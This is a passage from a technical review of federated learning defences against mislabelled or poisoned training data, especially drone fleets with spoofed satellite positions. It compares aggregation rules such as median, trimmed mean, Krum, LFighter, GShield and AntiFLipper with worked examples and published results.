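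In a further test, the researchers increased the number of participants from six, with one poisoned, to 24, with 12 poisoned, and SAFELOC's error stayed stable. They do not explain how six phones became 24 participants or which corruption they used. If they flipped labels, the result is less surprising than it looks, because half of the labels would be spread at random over 59 wrong points. Each wrong point would get less than 1 per cent of all labels, so the right point would remain by far the most common label.

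A spoofed receiver would be a harder test because its errors can be consistent. A steady offset of ten metres would move every label ten points along the path, and if half the phones shared it, the wrong point would have as many labels as the right one. Every phone in the study also covered the same paths, so the study did not test the case where averaging gives the least protection, when only one phone supplies data for a corridor.

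The same group has since turned to systems that train continuously, because buildings and phones keep changing. In *ARMOR*, Gufran, Singampalli and Pasricha (2026) describe a server that learns how the shared model's parameters have changed over past rounds and predicts their next values. It compares each update with the prediction and reduces the effect of those that deviate. They report mean errors up to 8.0 times lower than those of other indoor systems, and worst-case errors up to 4.97 times lower. The attacks they tested were model poisoning, so these figures do not show how well the method handles a phone that trains correctly on false positions.

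### Cars that learn from satellite positions

Labels for models that output coordinates can be wrong by any amount, unlike labels for classifiers. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) studied a regression model that predicts a car's path from one camera image. The path is 17 points ahead of the car, five metres apart at first and further apart beyond 40 metres. The labels came automatically from the cars' satellite receivers and motion sensors, much as in the drone fleet.

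The researchers used about 80,000 images from 14 European countries and randomly divided the training images among 40 simulated cars. The server picked ten cars for each of 30 rounds. Each car received 60 new images per round, because a real car may not have room to store old ones. A pretrained network supplied the image features, and the loss was the absolute error in each coordinate.

Four of the 40 cars had false labels. In the plain form of label corruption, these cars multiplied every point of the recorded path by −100, so a point 5 metres ahead of the car became a point 500 metres behind it. The researchers measured the shared model's loss on test images, averaged over the last ten rounds and over ten runs, but give no unit for it. Under federated averaging, the loss rose from its normal 3.11 to 7.92.

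That rise is modest for labels that are so wrong, probably because the absolute-error loss limits the influence of very large label errors as long as local training is short. Each car took only about six training steps per round.

The number of cars with mislabelled data also varied by chance from round to round. When a server picks ten cars out of 40, it picks none of the four with mislabelled data in about 30 per cent of rounds, one in 44 per cent and two or more in 26 per cent.

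Garg and colleagues compared eight defences:

| Defence | How it limits a car's influence | Score with correct labels | Score with false labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain averaging | 3.11 | 7.92 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the two lowest and two highest | 3.16 | 4.02 |
| FLTrust | Favours updates that agree with one from trusted data | 3.04 | 3.62 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages the six updates most like the rest | 3.46 | 3.45 |
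| PCA Defence | Drops the four updates least like the rest | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Krum | Keeps only the update most like the rest | 3.56 | 3.38 |
| Loss Defence | Drops the four updates that do worst on trusted data | 3.03 | 3.07 |
| LFR | Drops the four cars that most worsen the combined model on trusted data | 3.06 | 3.06 |
| LossFusion | Runs Loss Defence and LFR and keeps the better model | 2.99 | 3.04 |

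All eight defences removed most of the damage. Trimmed mean was the weakest, partly because in about 4 per cent of rounds three or four of the ten cars had false labels, which is more than the number of values it drops from either end. The three defences that test models on trusted images lost almost nothing.

When all labels were correct, Krum's score was 14 per cent worse than plain averaging's, because Krum discards nine of the ten updates. Its score was slightly better with false labels than without them, which is probably chance and suggests that gaps of 0.1 or 0.2 between defences mean little. The researchers also set up the defences with the true number of malicious cars, which the operator of a drone fleet would have to guess.

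Attacks on the updates were far more destructive. One simple attack raised the undefended score to about 250. Only Loss Defence and LossFusion kept the score near normal against an attack that Garg and colleagues designed to resemble honest training. The researchers also built a backdoor and concluded that no existing defence effectively countered it. A defence that works well against false labels may therefore fail against a participant who controls the update.

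The car experiment differs from the drone fleet in what its labels measure. Each label is a path relative to the car's own starting point. If the receiver's error is $e_0$ at the start and $e_i$ at point $i$, the label becomes

$$(p_i + e_i) - (p_0 + e_0) = (p_i - p_0) + (e_i - e_0)$$

A steady offset in the reported position cancels out. If a spoofed receiver placed the car 40 metres too far east for the whole drive, every label would still be correct, whereas a drone model that learns absolute positions would learn the full 40-metre error. Slow drift also does little harm, since a drift of 2 metres a minute adds a third of a metre over a stretch that takes ten seconds to drive. The main danger is a sudden jump in the reported position, for example when a receiver switches from genuine to counterfeit signals.

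Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their random division of the images is unrealistic, because successive images from a real car share the same surroundings and weather. The random division also gave cars with correct labels images of every kind of road. As in the phone experiment, nobody tested what happens when the only participant with data from a place has mislabelled that data.

### Drones with faulty memory

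In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) trained drones to navigate, but they introduced hardware faults, in which bits in a computer's memory or in a transmission flip at random. They chose these faults because earlier studies had already fed false data to federated reinforcement learning.

Their main experiment used four simulated drones in realistic 3D environments. The drones had no destination and earned rewards for staying away from obstacles. Each used a camera image to choose one of 25 actions. The researchers first trained the flight policy centrally, then let the drones refine it together, and caused faults at a single random step. They repeated each case 100 times and measured the average distance the drones flew before a collision. A simpler experiment, with 1,000 repetitions, used 12 simulated agents that had to find their way through mazes of 10 by 10 squares.

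The server did not send all drones the same model at first. It gave drone $i$ a mixture of its own parameters and those of the others:

$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \alpha\, w_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne i} w_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of drones and $\alpha$ is the weight on a drone's own parameters. As training goes on, $\alpha$ approaches $1/n$, and the rule becomes an equal average. A fault that adds $\delta$ to one drone's parameter then adds only $\delta/n$ to the mixture.

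Wan and colleagues compared fleets of two, four and six drones, in which a single faulty drone contributes a half, a quarter and a sixth of the average. Larger fleets coped better with a faulty drone, partly because averaging diluted its errors more. The healthy drones also helped the faulty one recover by sending it good parameters. A policy that has learned from more environments is also better at finding a safe action when something goes wrong. In the maze experiment, policies from larger groups separated good actions from bad ones more clearly.

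Faults at the server were worse because every drone received the bad parameters at once, with no averaging to dilute them first. The next average then contains the shared error in full, and only further training can remove it. Larger fleets still did better than smaller ones after a server fault, which the researchers attribute to the broader experience used to train the policy.

The labelling error most like a server fault is one that all drones share, such as a wrong map datum. A larger fleet doesn't help, because every update contains the same mistake.

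Performance usually recovered after faults early in training, but severe faults near the end lowered it. Similarly, false labels did the most damage in the last rounds of the photograph experiments. When the drones communicated less often, faults on a drone became more harmful because it received correct parameters less often. Server faults became less harmful because the server passed them on less often.

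However, unlike a flipped bit, which is a single event, false labels stay in a drone's storage and affect every later round until somebody deletes or corrects them. The quick recovery that Wan and colleagues observed applies only after that.

Their alarm would not detect false labels either. It goes off when a drone's reward stays more than 25 per cent below normal for 50 training episodes in the mazes or 200 for the drones. If one drone is affected, the server sends it a saved copy of the model. If more than half are, the server itself goes back to a saved copy. With this method the drones again flew more than 712 metres before a collision. A position model has no such reward, and its loss can fall as smoothly on false labels as on correct ones. Even in reinforcement learning, the alarm could fail if the drone calculates its reward from a false position.

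### Wrong labels on drones, but not wrong positions

Kostage, Adepu and colleagues (2025) tested label flipping on equipment meant for drones in *Federated Learning-enabled Network Incident Anomaly Detection Optimization for Drone Swarms*, using AERPAW, an American test site for drones and wireless networks. Two to five drone nodes trained a model to distinguish normal network traffic from attacks, and a fixed ground node averaged their models. The researchers changed 33 or 66 per cent of the labels on one drone node.

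Adversarial training, in which the model also trains on deliberately altered inputs, was the most effective defence at both levels. It worked less well against false labels than against noise in the inputs. With a third of the labels wrong, it also increased the time for a run on active drones from 232 seconds without a defence to 531 seconds.

Kostage and colleagues describe drones in full flight, but they also refer to emulated scenarios and simulated flight paths. Battery use was the same however much computing the drones did, which the researchers take as a sign that the test environment may not fully match reality. Training lasted at most three rounds, so the experiment can't show how errors build up over a longer period. A misclassified network message also has no direct effect on where a drone flies.

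Demir and colleagues found that the harm from false labels spread several links away from the mislabelled vehicles in the network of 94 vehicles that shared models without a server. Reversing all the labels of the 70 vehicles that learned best on their own lowered average accuracy to 53 per cent, about as good as guessing. A drone in a fleet of this kind could pick up a learned error from another drone that it never contacts directly.

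*Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* (2026) examines drones that drop out of training rather than false labels. Its experiments compared fleets whose drones held similar data with fleets whose drones held different data. When the data differed, losing a drone that held much of the data on particular classes disproportionately harmed performance on those classes. This supports the argument for correcting a drone's labels, rather than excluding the drone, when no other drone has photographed the same area.

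Research on satellite spoofing in drone fleets mostly trains models to recognise counterfeit signals, as in *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026), where the labels record whether a signal is genuine. Ajakwe and Kim come closer to the problem of drones training on false positions, because their design gives a drone less influence on the shared model when its satellite position looks suspicious. But their results table compares training methods on recorded spoofing data and does not include drones that trained on false positions.

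### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to test false position labels in the federated training of a drone's navigation model, either in simulation or in flight. Companies or armed forces may have run such tests without publishing them. The four nearest studies each lack something essential:

| Study | False position labels | Input | Participants | Effect on flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
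| Singampalli and colleagues | Yes, at random | Wi-Fi signals | Phones | Not measured |
| Garg and colleagues | Yes, as relative paths | Camera images | Simulated cars | Not applicable |
| Wan and colleagues | No, memory faults | Camera images | Simulated drones | Distance before collision |
| Kostage and colleagues | No, network traffic classes | Network data | Drone test nodes | No link to navigation |

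Researchers also tend to treat false labels and false satellite positions as separate subjects. The abstract of a University of Missouri thesis on drone swarms, *Improving resilience in federated learning against data poisoning and network disruption*, lists label flipping under data poisoning and location spoofing under network disruption. A drone that records training images while its satellite receiver is being spoofed has both problems.

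Singampalli and colleagues used random wrong locations, and Garg and colleagues used paths that any plausibility check would reject. One gap is that neither group tested a steady offset of 10 or 40 metres, which would be harder to notice.

Another gap in both studies is that participants with correct labels had data on the same places or kinds of road as those with false labels. Neither study tested several participants with the same offset, which a single spoofing transmitter could cause.

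The effect on an actual flight is also unknown. Wan and colleagues measured flight distance, but their drones avoided obstacles without estimating a position. Nobody has put a model trained on false positions into a navigation system with a Kalman filter and recorded how far the drone strayed, or how soon it recovered after the operator corrected the labels.

Researchers could run a simulated test without new hardware. They could divide a public set of drone images by area among ten participants, shift one participant's labels by 10, 40 or 400 metres, and vary how many others have photographed the same streets. They would have to report the error for each street separately. If they trained the network with squared error, they could compare the results for a 40-metre shift with the simple averaging model's limits of 4 metres for the best-covered areas and 40 metres for the worst-covered.

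## Finding mislabelling by comparing participants' updates

When one drone's update differs sharply from the rest, the server can use robust aggregation rules to limit that update's effect without knowing whose labels are wrong. An operator who wants to inspect the drone's receiver, correct its labels or leave it out of the next round needs to identify the drone separately.

For both tasks, the server needs access to each update. Secure aggregation gives it only their sum, which is enough to compute a mean but not a median, so a fleet that uses secure aggregation needs further cryptography.

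### Four rules and ten updates

In the first round of the 40-metre example, the tenth drone sent an update of +20 metres and the others sent 0. Honest updates usually vary a little, so suppose instead that the ten drones send −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 20 metres. Averaging these with equal weights gives 2 metres. The nine honest updates add up to zero, so the mean is a tenth of whatever the last drone sends. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates can withstand even one participant that is free to send anything.

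The median is the middle value, or the point halfway between the two middle values when the number of updates is even. Real updates contain many parameters, and the server takes the median of each one separately:

$$\Delta_{\text{med},j} = \operatorname{med}\{\Delta_{1,j}, \ldots, \Delta_{n,j}\}$$

Here $\Delta_{i,j}$ is participant $i$'s change to parameter $j$, and $n$ is the number of participants. The median of the ten updates is 0.

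The trimmed mean drops a share $\beta$ of the values at each end and averages the rest, again for each parameter separately:

$$\Delta_{\text{trim},j} = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{\Delta \in U_j}\Delta$$

where $U_j$ contains the values that remain. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the server drops −2 and 20, and the other eight average 0.25 metres. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes the median and the trimmed mean as simple, fast and effective for models with few parameters.

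Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one of the updates and discards the others. In the version that *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) sets out, the server gives each update a score,

$$S_i = \sum_{j \in C_i}\lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

where $C_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ other updates closest to update $i$, and $f$ is the number of bad updates the operator wants to allow for. The lowest score wins. If $f$ is 1, each score adds up seven distances. An update of 0 scores 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6, while the update of 20 scores 137, so Krum picks 0.

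The next table shows how the results change if the last drone sends 200 metres, or if more drones send 20. With two bad updates, the values are −2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 20 and 20. With five, they are −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and five updates of 20.

| Rule | One at 20 m | One at 200 m | Two at 20 m | Five at 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 m | 20 m | 3.8 m | 10 m |
| Median | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 10.5 m |
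| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 2.5 m | 10.1 m |
| Krum, allowing for one | 0 m | 0 m | 0 m | 20 m |

The median tolerates any share of bad updates below one half. The trimmed mean tolerates a share of up to $\beta$, which *Communication-efficient Byzantine-robust distributed learning with statistical guarantee* (2021) also defines as less than one half. In the case with two bad updates, the trimmed mean drops one and keeps the other. Krum requires at least $2f+3$ participants to tolerate $f$ bad updates, so it can tolerate three in a fleet of ten and 23 in a fleet of fifty.

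Five drones within range of the same spoofing transmitter would defeat all four rules. Krum does worst because the five false updates are identical, so they are closer to one another than the honest updates are.

These errors can build up over several rounds. The drones would send the ten updates if each moved halfway from zero to its own best offset, and those best offsets were −4, −2, −2, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 4 and 40 metres. After repeated rounds, the shared offset ends up at 4 metres under the mean, 0.5 metres under the trimmed mean and 0 under the median or Krum.

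### What robust aggregation costs

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how the error of the median and the trimmed mean depends on the size of the system. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of $m$ participants is bad and each participant has $s$ examples. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the error under the trimmed mean is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{s\,m}}$$

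The median adds a term of $1/s$ but requires weaker assumptions. With one bad drone in ten and 1,000 images per drone, the first term is about 0.003 and the second 0.01. One bad drone may therefore add little to the error caused by limited data, although these terms do not measure error in metres. The result assumes that all honest participants draw their examples from the same source.

Large models are harder to protect. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), the worst-case error of a median or trimmed mean computed separately for each parameter grows with the square root of the number of parameters, if the only assumption is that honest updates have limited spread in every direction. The paper's own rules avoid that growth.

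Robust rules can also lower a model's accuracy when every label is correct. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs with 20 honest participants. The classifier reached 82.0 per cent accuracy with plain averaging, 81.2 with the trimmed mean, 73.5 with Krum and 62.1 with the median. Each participant computed its update from a single small batch, so the honest updates were probably noisy. Krum keeps only one update and the median keeps only the middle value, so they lose the benefit of averaging out that noise. A drone that trains on all its images each round should send a less noisy update.

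The operator still cannot tell from these results which drone to inspect. The trimmed mean dropped the honest −2 along with the false 20, and in a real model it may drop a drone's value for one parameter and keep it for the next. Krum's scores are more informative, since the honest updates score between 6 and 14 and the tenth drone's scores 137. But with millions of parameters, most of the distance between two updates can come from differences unrelated to false labels, so identification methods usually compare only a small part of the update.

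### Separating participants by one class's parameters

After their label-flipping experiments, Tolpegin and colleagues presented a method for finding the participants who had flipped labels. It uses the classifier's final layer, which has one output node per class, because a false label changes the gradient at only two of those nodes.

The server first chooses a class that somebody may have relabelled. In every round it subtracts the shared model from each participant's model and keeps only the parameters connected to that class's output node. After collecting these differences over many rounds, it standardises them so that each parameter has a mean of zero and the same spread. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the differences vary most, and plots each difference as a point along the first two directions.

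Tolpegin and colleagues tested the method on rounds 10 to 200, with mislabelled data held by 2, 4, 10 and 20 per cent of the 50 participants. In every plot, the points for these participants formed a visibly separate group. Updates normally change as a model learns, but the groups remained separate over the 190 rounds. At 2 per cent, only one participant had mislabelled data, and it would have taken part in about 19 of those rounds, so the server needs a long record to detect a pattern.

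The procedure produces a plot, and the paper gives no threshold for accusing a participant and no rate of missed or false accusations. If the server doesn't know which class to suspect, it has to repeat the analysis for each one. A fleet with 100 map cells would need 100 plots, and an operator who looks through that many is likely to find some that show two groups by chance.

### Clustering the updates automatically

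Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, explained why the final layer is so informative and automated the decision. Their method is known as LFighter. They had one participant train a network with about 11 million parameters twice on the same photographs, once with correct labels and once with every cat labelled as a dog. They then measured the angle between the two resulting gradients:

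| Part of the update | Angle between correct and mislabelled |
|---|---|
| All parameters | 0.41° |
| Final layer | 69° |
| Cat and dog nodes | 115° |
| The other classes' nodes | 18° |

The false labels were barely detectable in the update as a whole, but at the two affected nodes the mislabelled gradient pointed away from the correct one and was nearly three times as large. This difference persists during training because honest participants' updates keep raising the cat score for pictures of cats, while the mislabelled participant's updates keep lowering it. The updates agree on the remaining classes, so those gradients shrink as the model improves.

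LFighter runs in every round:

1. The server converts each update into a gradient and keeps the final layer.
2. It adds up the size of the gradient at each node over all participants, and treats the two nodes with the largest totals as the suspected pair of classes.
3. It divides the participants into two clusters according to their gradients at those two nodes, using k-means, which places each point in the cluster with the nearest centre.
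4. It scores both clusters, discards the one with the lower score and averages the remaining updates.

The score of a cluster $C$ is

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{|C|}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i \in C}\max_{j \in C}\theta_{ij}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the gradients of participants $i$ and $j$. The first factor is low for a small cluster and the second for a tight one. Suppose eight honest drones have an average largest angle of 60 degrees and two mislabelled drones have one of 20 degrees. The honest cluster scores 0.8 × 60 = 48 and the other 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the server discards the two mislabelled drones. Even if five drones shared the false labels, their score of 10 would still be below the honest drones' 30. The median and Krum failed in the example with five false updates because neither counts tightness as a warning sign.

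The method always discards somebody. With correct labels throughout, k-means still produces two clusters. If six drones fall into one and four into the other, with the same average angle of 60 degrees, the scores are 36 and 24 and the server drops four honest drones. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that always form two clusters. A cluster of one has no angle to measure, scores zero and always loses. That is the right outcome if the lone drone has a faulty receiver, but not if it merely photographed an unusual street. (Jebreel and colleagues use a different clustering procedure when each participant holds only one class.)

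### Looking for participants that move together

FoolsGold assumes that participants with a common purpose send similar updates, and reduces the influence of those that resemble each other too closely. A related method, CONTRA, adds a reputation score and stops selecting participants whose reputation is low. The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_j) = \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta_j\rVert}$$

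which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. It ignores their size. In the ten-update example, +1 and +20 have a similarity of 1.

FoolsGold treats similar updates as suspicious, whereas Krum prefers updates with close neighbours. FoolsGold therefore suits a fleet in which one transmitter has given several drones the same false offset, but it cannot detect a single drone with a wrong map datum. Jebreel and colleagues warn that it also penalises honest participants with similar data. Two drones that survey the same streets could be penalised in this way, even though their updates should be similar.

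### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, avoid having to decide in each round what honest behaviour looks like. Training starts with 5, 10 or 15 safe rounds, in which the server assumes that nobody has false labels. It clusters the final-layer gradients by cosine similarity, keeps the larger and denser cluster, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores. In later rounds it accepts participant $i$ only if

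$$\frac{|\text{sim}_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

for a chosen threshold $z$. If $z$ were 2 and honest scores followed a bell curve, the server would reject an honest drone in about 5 per cent of the rounds it joined.

The tests used 50 participants. Half took part in each round, and 5 to 25 per cent had false labels. Two data sets contained network traffic and two contained images. After five safe rounds, with a quarter of the participants mislabelled, the model using GShield recognised 92.3 per cent of the affected class in pictures of clothing, compared with 80.5 to 88.8 per cent under the four other defences. On one of the traffic data sets, it recognised 76.8 per cent with GShield and less than 1 per cent with the others. The results tables do not list how many mislabelled participants GShield caught or how many honest ones it rejected.

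Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its tables support. The text reports a gain of about 23 per cent on clothing when 5 per cent of participants have mislabelled data, but the table for that setting shows GShield at 95.9 per cent and the other methods at 93.3 to 95.6 per cent.

A drone operator could arrange safe rounds by collecting the first images away from known interference and checking some positions by hand. But if all the drones already had the wrong map datum, GShield would record their shared error as normal.

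Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, compare a single number from each participant in place of its update. Before training, the participant's device tests the current shared model on its own examples and reports how often the model agrees with its labels. A model shaped mainly by honest data should agree less with false ones. The server adjusts its trust in participant $k$ by

$$\tau_k \leftarrow \tau_k \pm \eta\,(\bar a - a_k)^2$$

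where $a_k$ is the reported accuracy, $\bar a$ is the average and $\eta$ is 0.1. It subtracts if the participant is below average and adds if it is above, then rescales the trust values so that they sum to one and uses them as weights. From the third round on, it counts how often a participant's trust is below 0.0005, and after six such rounds it excludes that participant permanently.

Because the method squares the difference, it finds gross errors much faster than small ones. Suppose ten drones each start with a trust of 0.1, and the shared model agrees with 90 per cent of the honest labels. A drone with only false labels would be excluded after about eight rounds. A drone with 5 per cent false labels, and accuracy 5 points lower as a result, would lose about 0.0002 of trust per round and need nearly 500 rounds to fall below the threshold.

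AntiFLipper has the clearest detection results of the recent methods. In tests on handwritten digits, it found all 40 participants with false labels in a group of 100, and on photographs it found all 8 in a group of 20, without excluding any honest participant. It had found them all by round 11 for digits and round 18 for photographs, including in tests where participants had different mixtures of classes. But in every test 40 per cent of participants had false labels, and those participants had swapped all ten classes in pairs, which is much easier to notice than one relabelled class.

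The absence of false alarms also calls for some caution. If each of 60 honest participants had an independent 5 per cent chance of exclusion, about one run in twenty would still exclude none of them. At the same rate, a group of nine honest drones would have a 37 per cent chance of having at least one excluded.

Rahman and colleagues assume that participants cannot tamper with the accuracy they report. That assumption is reasonable for a drone with a spoofed receiver, whose operator has no reason to lie, but not for a participant that falsifies its labels on purpose. Permanent exclusion is also unsuitable for a spoofed drone whose receiver has recovered.

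EnCAgg relies on a few participants that the server already knows to be honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers by principal component analysis, and uses the distance between two known honest participants as a radius. It then clusters the points with DBSCAN, which links points within that radius of one another and leaves out isolated ones. The server uses the known participants to decide which cluster to trust. Before a second round of clustering, a small neural network generates artificial points near the edge of the trusted cluster, so that honest updates slightly further out can join it. The server discards the updates that remain outside the cluster.

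In the ten-update example, suppose the server knows that the drones that sent −1 and 1 are honest, which gives a radius of 2 metres. The nine honest updates form one cluster, which excludes the update of 20 metres because it is 18 metres from its nearest neighbour. The choice of known drones matters, because two that both sent 0 would give a radius of zero. But this approach does not need an honest majority. If five drones sent 20, the server could still use the known drones to identify the honest cluster.

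Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg against model poisoning, in which malicious participants alter their updates. With up to 60 per cent of participants malicious, EnCAgg kept accuracy on photographs above 80 per cent, within about 1.5 percentage points of its accuracy without attacks. The experiments did not include drones that train correctly on false positions.

| Method | Data | Share of bad participants | Bad participants found | Honest participants rejected |
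|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | Photographs, clothing | 2–20% | Separate groups in plots | No rate given |
| GShield | Network traffic, clothing, digits | 5–25% | No rate in the results tables | No rate in the results tables |
| AntiFLipper | Digits, photographs | 40% | All | None |
| EnCAgg | Digits, photographs, news recommendations | 10% and 60% in the main tests, with altered updates | Only model performance measured | Only model performance measured |

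In each case the developers tested their own method. Pravija Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) that studies in this field differ in their data, attacks and measures, which makes it hard to compare defences or judge their practical relevance.

Rahman and colleagues partly remedy this by testing older methods under the same conditions as their own. The next table gives accuracy averaged over all rounds, with 40 per cent of participants holding mislabelled examples and similar data on every device.

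| Method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 51.9% | 47.2% |
| Median | 96.1% | 63.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 96.2% | 63.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 97.5% | 32.9% |
| FoolsGold | 0.4% | 70.1% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 97.5% | 70.3% |
| LFighter | 97.5% | 70.0% |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1% | 70.1% |

Tolpegin and colleagues' method and LFighter did well on both data sets in tests by other researchers, who were promoting a competing method. FoolsGold's accuracy on digits was below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that the model had learned the swapped labels. The 60 honest participants all had similar data, so FoolsGold may have suppressed their updates and kept those from participants with mislabelled data. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates with the best Krum scores, was among the best on digits but the worst on photographs, where the network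 was about 500 times larger.

### Coordinates instead of classes

The ten drones could use LFighter directly if their model chose among map cells. A false offset would usually affect many cells at once, but LFighter examines only two nodes. It may still work, since it did in the digit experiment, where all ten classes had false labels.

A model that outputs coordinates has one output node for east-west and one for north-south, rather than one for each place, and every image trains both. LFighter's search for the two most affected nodes would therefore select the same two each time. The aggregation rules work without classes, and two of them, Krum and the trimmed mean, removed most of the damage to a regression model in the experiment with simulated cars.

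The final layer remains useful for identification. Its east-west output is $F = u \cdot h + b$, where $h$ contains the image's features, $u$ the weights and $b$ a constant. With squared error, the gradients for a drone with $n$ images are

$$\nabla_b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (F_i - y_i), \qquad \nabla_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (F_i - y_i)\,h_i$$

Both gradients depend on the prediction minus the label, as the class gradients do in Jebreel and colleagues' analysis. The gradient for $b$ is the average disagreement, in metres, between the model and the drone's labels. If a drone's labels are all 40 metres too far east, this gradient shifts by 40. In the ten-drone example, $b$ is the only learned number, so the server could read the ten updates straight from the model.

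Checking $b$ alone would miss swapped areas because their errors cancel on average. The swap still changes the second gradient because the two areas have different features, so a server could apply principal component analysis or clustering to updates to the whole final layer. The network in the sketch experiment has 1,280 features per image, so this layer would have 2,562 parameters for two coordinates.

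The loss function affects how much the server can infer from an update. With straight-line distance as the loss, each image contributes a gradient of length one, which shows the direction of the disagreement between prediction and label but not its size. The errors of a drone with correct labels point in all directions and nearly cancel, while those of a drone with a 40-metre label offset mostly point the same way. The server could still identify the mislabelled drone, but could hardly tell a 40-metre offset from a 400-metre one. Long local training also weakens the link between the update and the label error, because the drone's model moves towards its own labels before the server receives the update.

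AntiFLipper's approach would carry over to a model that predicts coordinates if each drone reported its average position error in metres. Once the shared model's offset has settled at 4 metres, the tenth drone would report 36 metres and the others 4. GShield's similarity scores and EnCAgg's clusters do not depend on classes either, but none of the tests of these methods used such a model.

Coverage limits all of these signals. In areas that only the tenth drone has photographed, its labels differ from the shared model's predictions by 40 metres at first but by 23.9 metres after ten rounds, and the gap keeps shrinking as the model learns the false offset. The server is therefore most likely to catch the drone in the first few rounds, and an operator who starts comparing updates late in training may find nothing unusual in the area with the largest error.

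## Why unusual honest data looks like poisoning

Suppose only one of the ten drones has photographed a certain valley, and its position labels are correct. The shared model places every image of the valley 40 metres too far west, perhaps because a drone with a spoofed receiver trained it that way months ago. If the honest drone moves its copy of the model halfway towards its own labels, it sends a correction of +20 metres. The other nine drones have no images of the valley, so they send 0.

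If the shared model is instead right about the valley and the drone's labels are 40 metres too far east, the drone again sends +20 metres and the others send 0. The server receives the same ten updates in both cases, so a rule that uses only the updates must treat a needed correction and a false one the same way.

The median of these updates is 0, so the model's position error in the valley stays at 40 metres however long training lasts. The trimmed mean and Krum also return 0, and LFighter discards the update from any drone that forms a cluster by itself. Averaging removes 5 per cent of the remaining error in each round, which leaves 3.1 metres after 50 rounds. But if the drone's labels are false, averaging makes the model learn the false positions at the same rate.

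Whether averaging or the median is the better choice depends on how often such a disagreement comes from an honest drone. If four out of five do, averaging is wrong by 40 metres in one case out of five, which gives a mean error of 8 metres. The median is wrong by 40 metres in the other four, which gives a mean error of 32 metres. If spoofing causes most of the disagreements, the median has the smaller mean error. The operator has to estimate this proportion from other evidence, such as how often receivers in the area report interference.

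The valley is an extreme example of heterogeneous data, which differ in kind between participants. Nguyen and colleagues explain that such differences give honest participants different training goals and pull their updates in different directions. According to Pravija Raj P V and colleagues, earlier surveys tended to examine heterogeneous data and security separately, although a server that compares updates must handle both at once.

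### The guarantee for averaging

Peng and colleagues base their case for plain averaging on a comparison of two limits. The first, $\xi$, is a limit on how far any honest participant's gradient can lie from the honest average:

$$\max_{k \text{ honest}} \lVert \nabla f_k(w) - \nabla f(w) \rVert \le \xi$$

Here $f_k$ is participant $k$'s loss and $f$ is the average loss over the honest participants. $\xi$ is small when every drone in the fleet surveys the same streets, and the valley drone makes it large. $A$ is the corresponding limit for participants with mislabelled data, and $\delta$ is their share of all participants.

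With equal weights, the server's average $\bar g$ mixes the honest average gradient, $g_H$, with the mislabelled one, $g_M$:

$$\bar g = (1-\delta)\,g_H + \delta\,g_M, \qquad \lVert \bar g - g_H \rVert = \delta\,\lVert g_M - g_H \rVert \le \delta A$$

The error in the average therefore depends on how wrong the labels are and how many participants have them, but not on how much the honest participants differ from one another.

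They do matter for a robust rule, which has to identify which updates look normal. Peng and colleagues define a robust rule as one whose output lies within $\rho\xi$ of the honest average, for some number $\rho$. They prove that $\rho$ must be at least the smaller of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$ and 1, and that no such rule exists once half of the participants are mislabelled. With one mislabelled drone in ten ($\delta = 0.1$), $\rho$ is at least 0.125, compared with a factor of 0.1 for averaging. With three in ten ($\delta = 0.3$), it is at least 0.75, compared with 0.3.

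Averaging therefore has the better guarantee if $A$ is no larger than $\xi$. Peng and colleagues show that the two are of the same order in softmax regression when each honest participant holds a single class that no other honest participant has. An honest drone with images of only one map cell then pulls the model about as hard as a drone with mislabelled images does. With ten classes and nine honest participants, Peng and colleagues' formulas would still allow $A$ to be about eight times $\xi$, but the measured values in their experiments were close.

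The next table gives the order of the remaining error when $A$ and $\xi$ are comparable. The error is the squared gradient of the honest loss, and the last two columns use $\xi = 1$ and omit constants. Centred clipping limits how far any one update can pull the result away from a starting point. FABA repeatedly drops the update furthest from the average of those that remain.

| Rule | Order of the error | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.3$ |
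|---|---|---|---|
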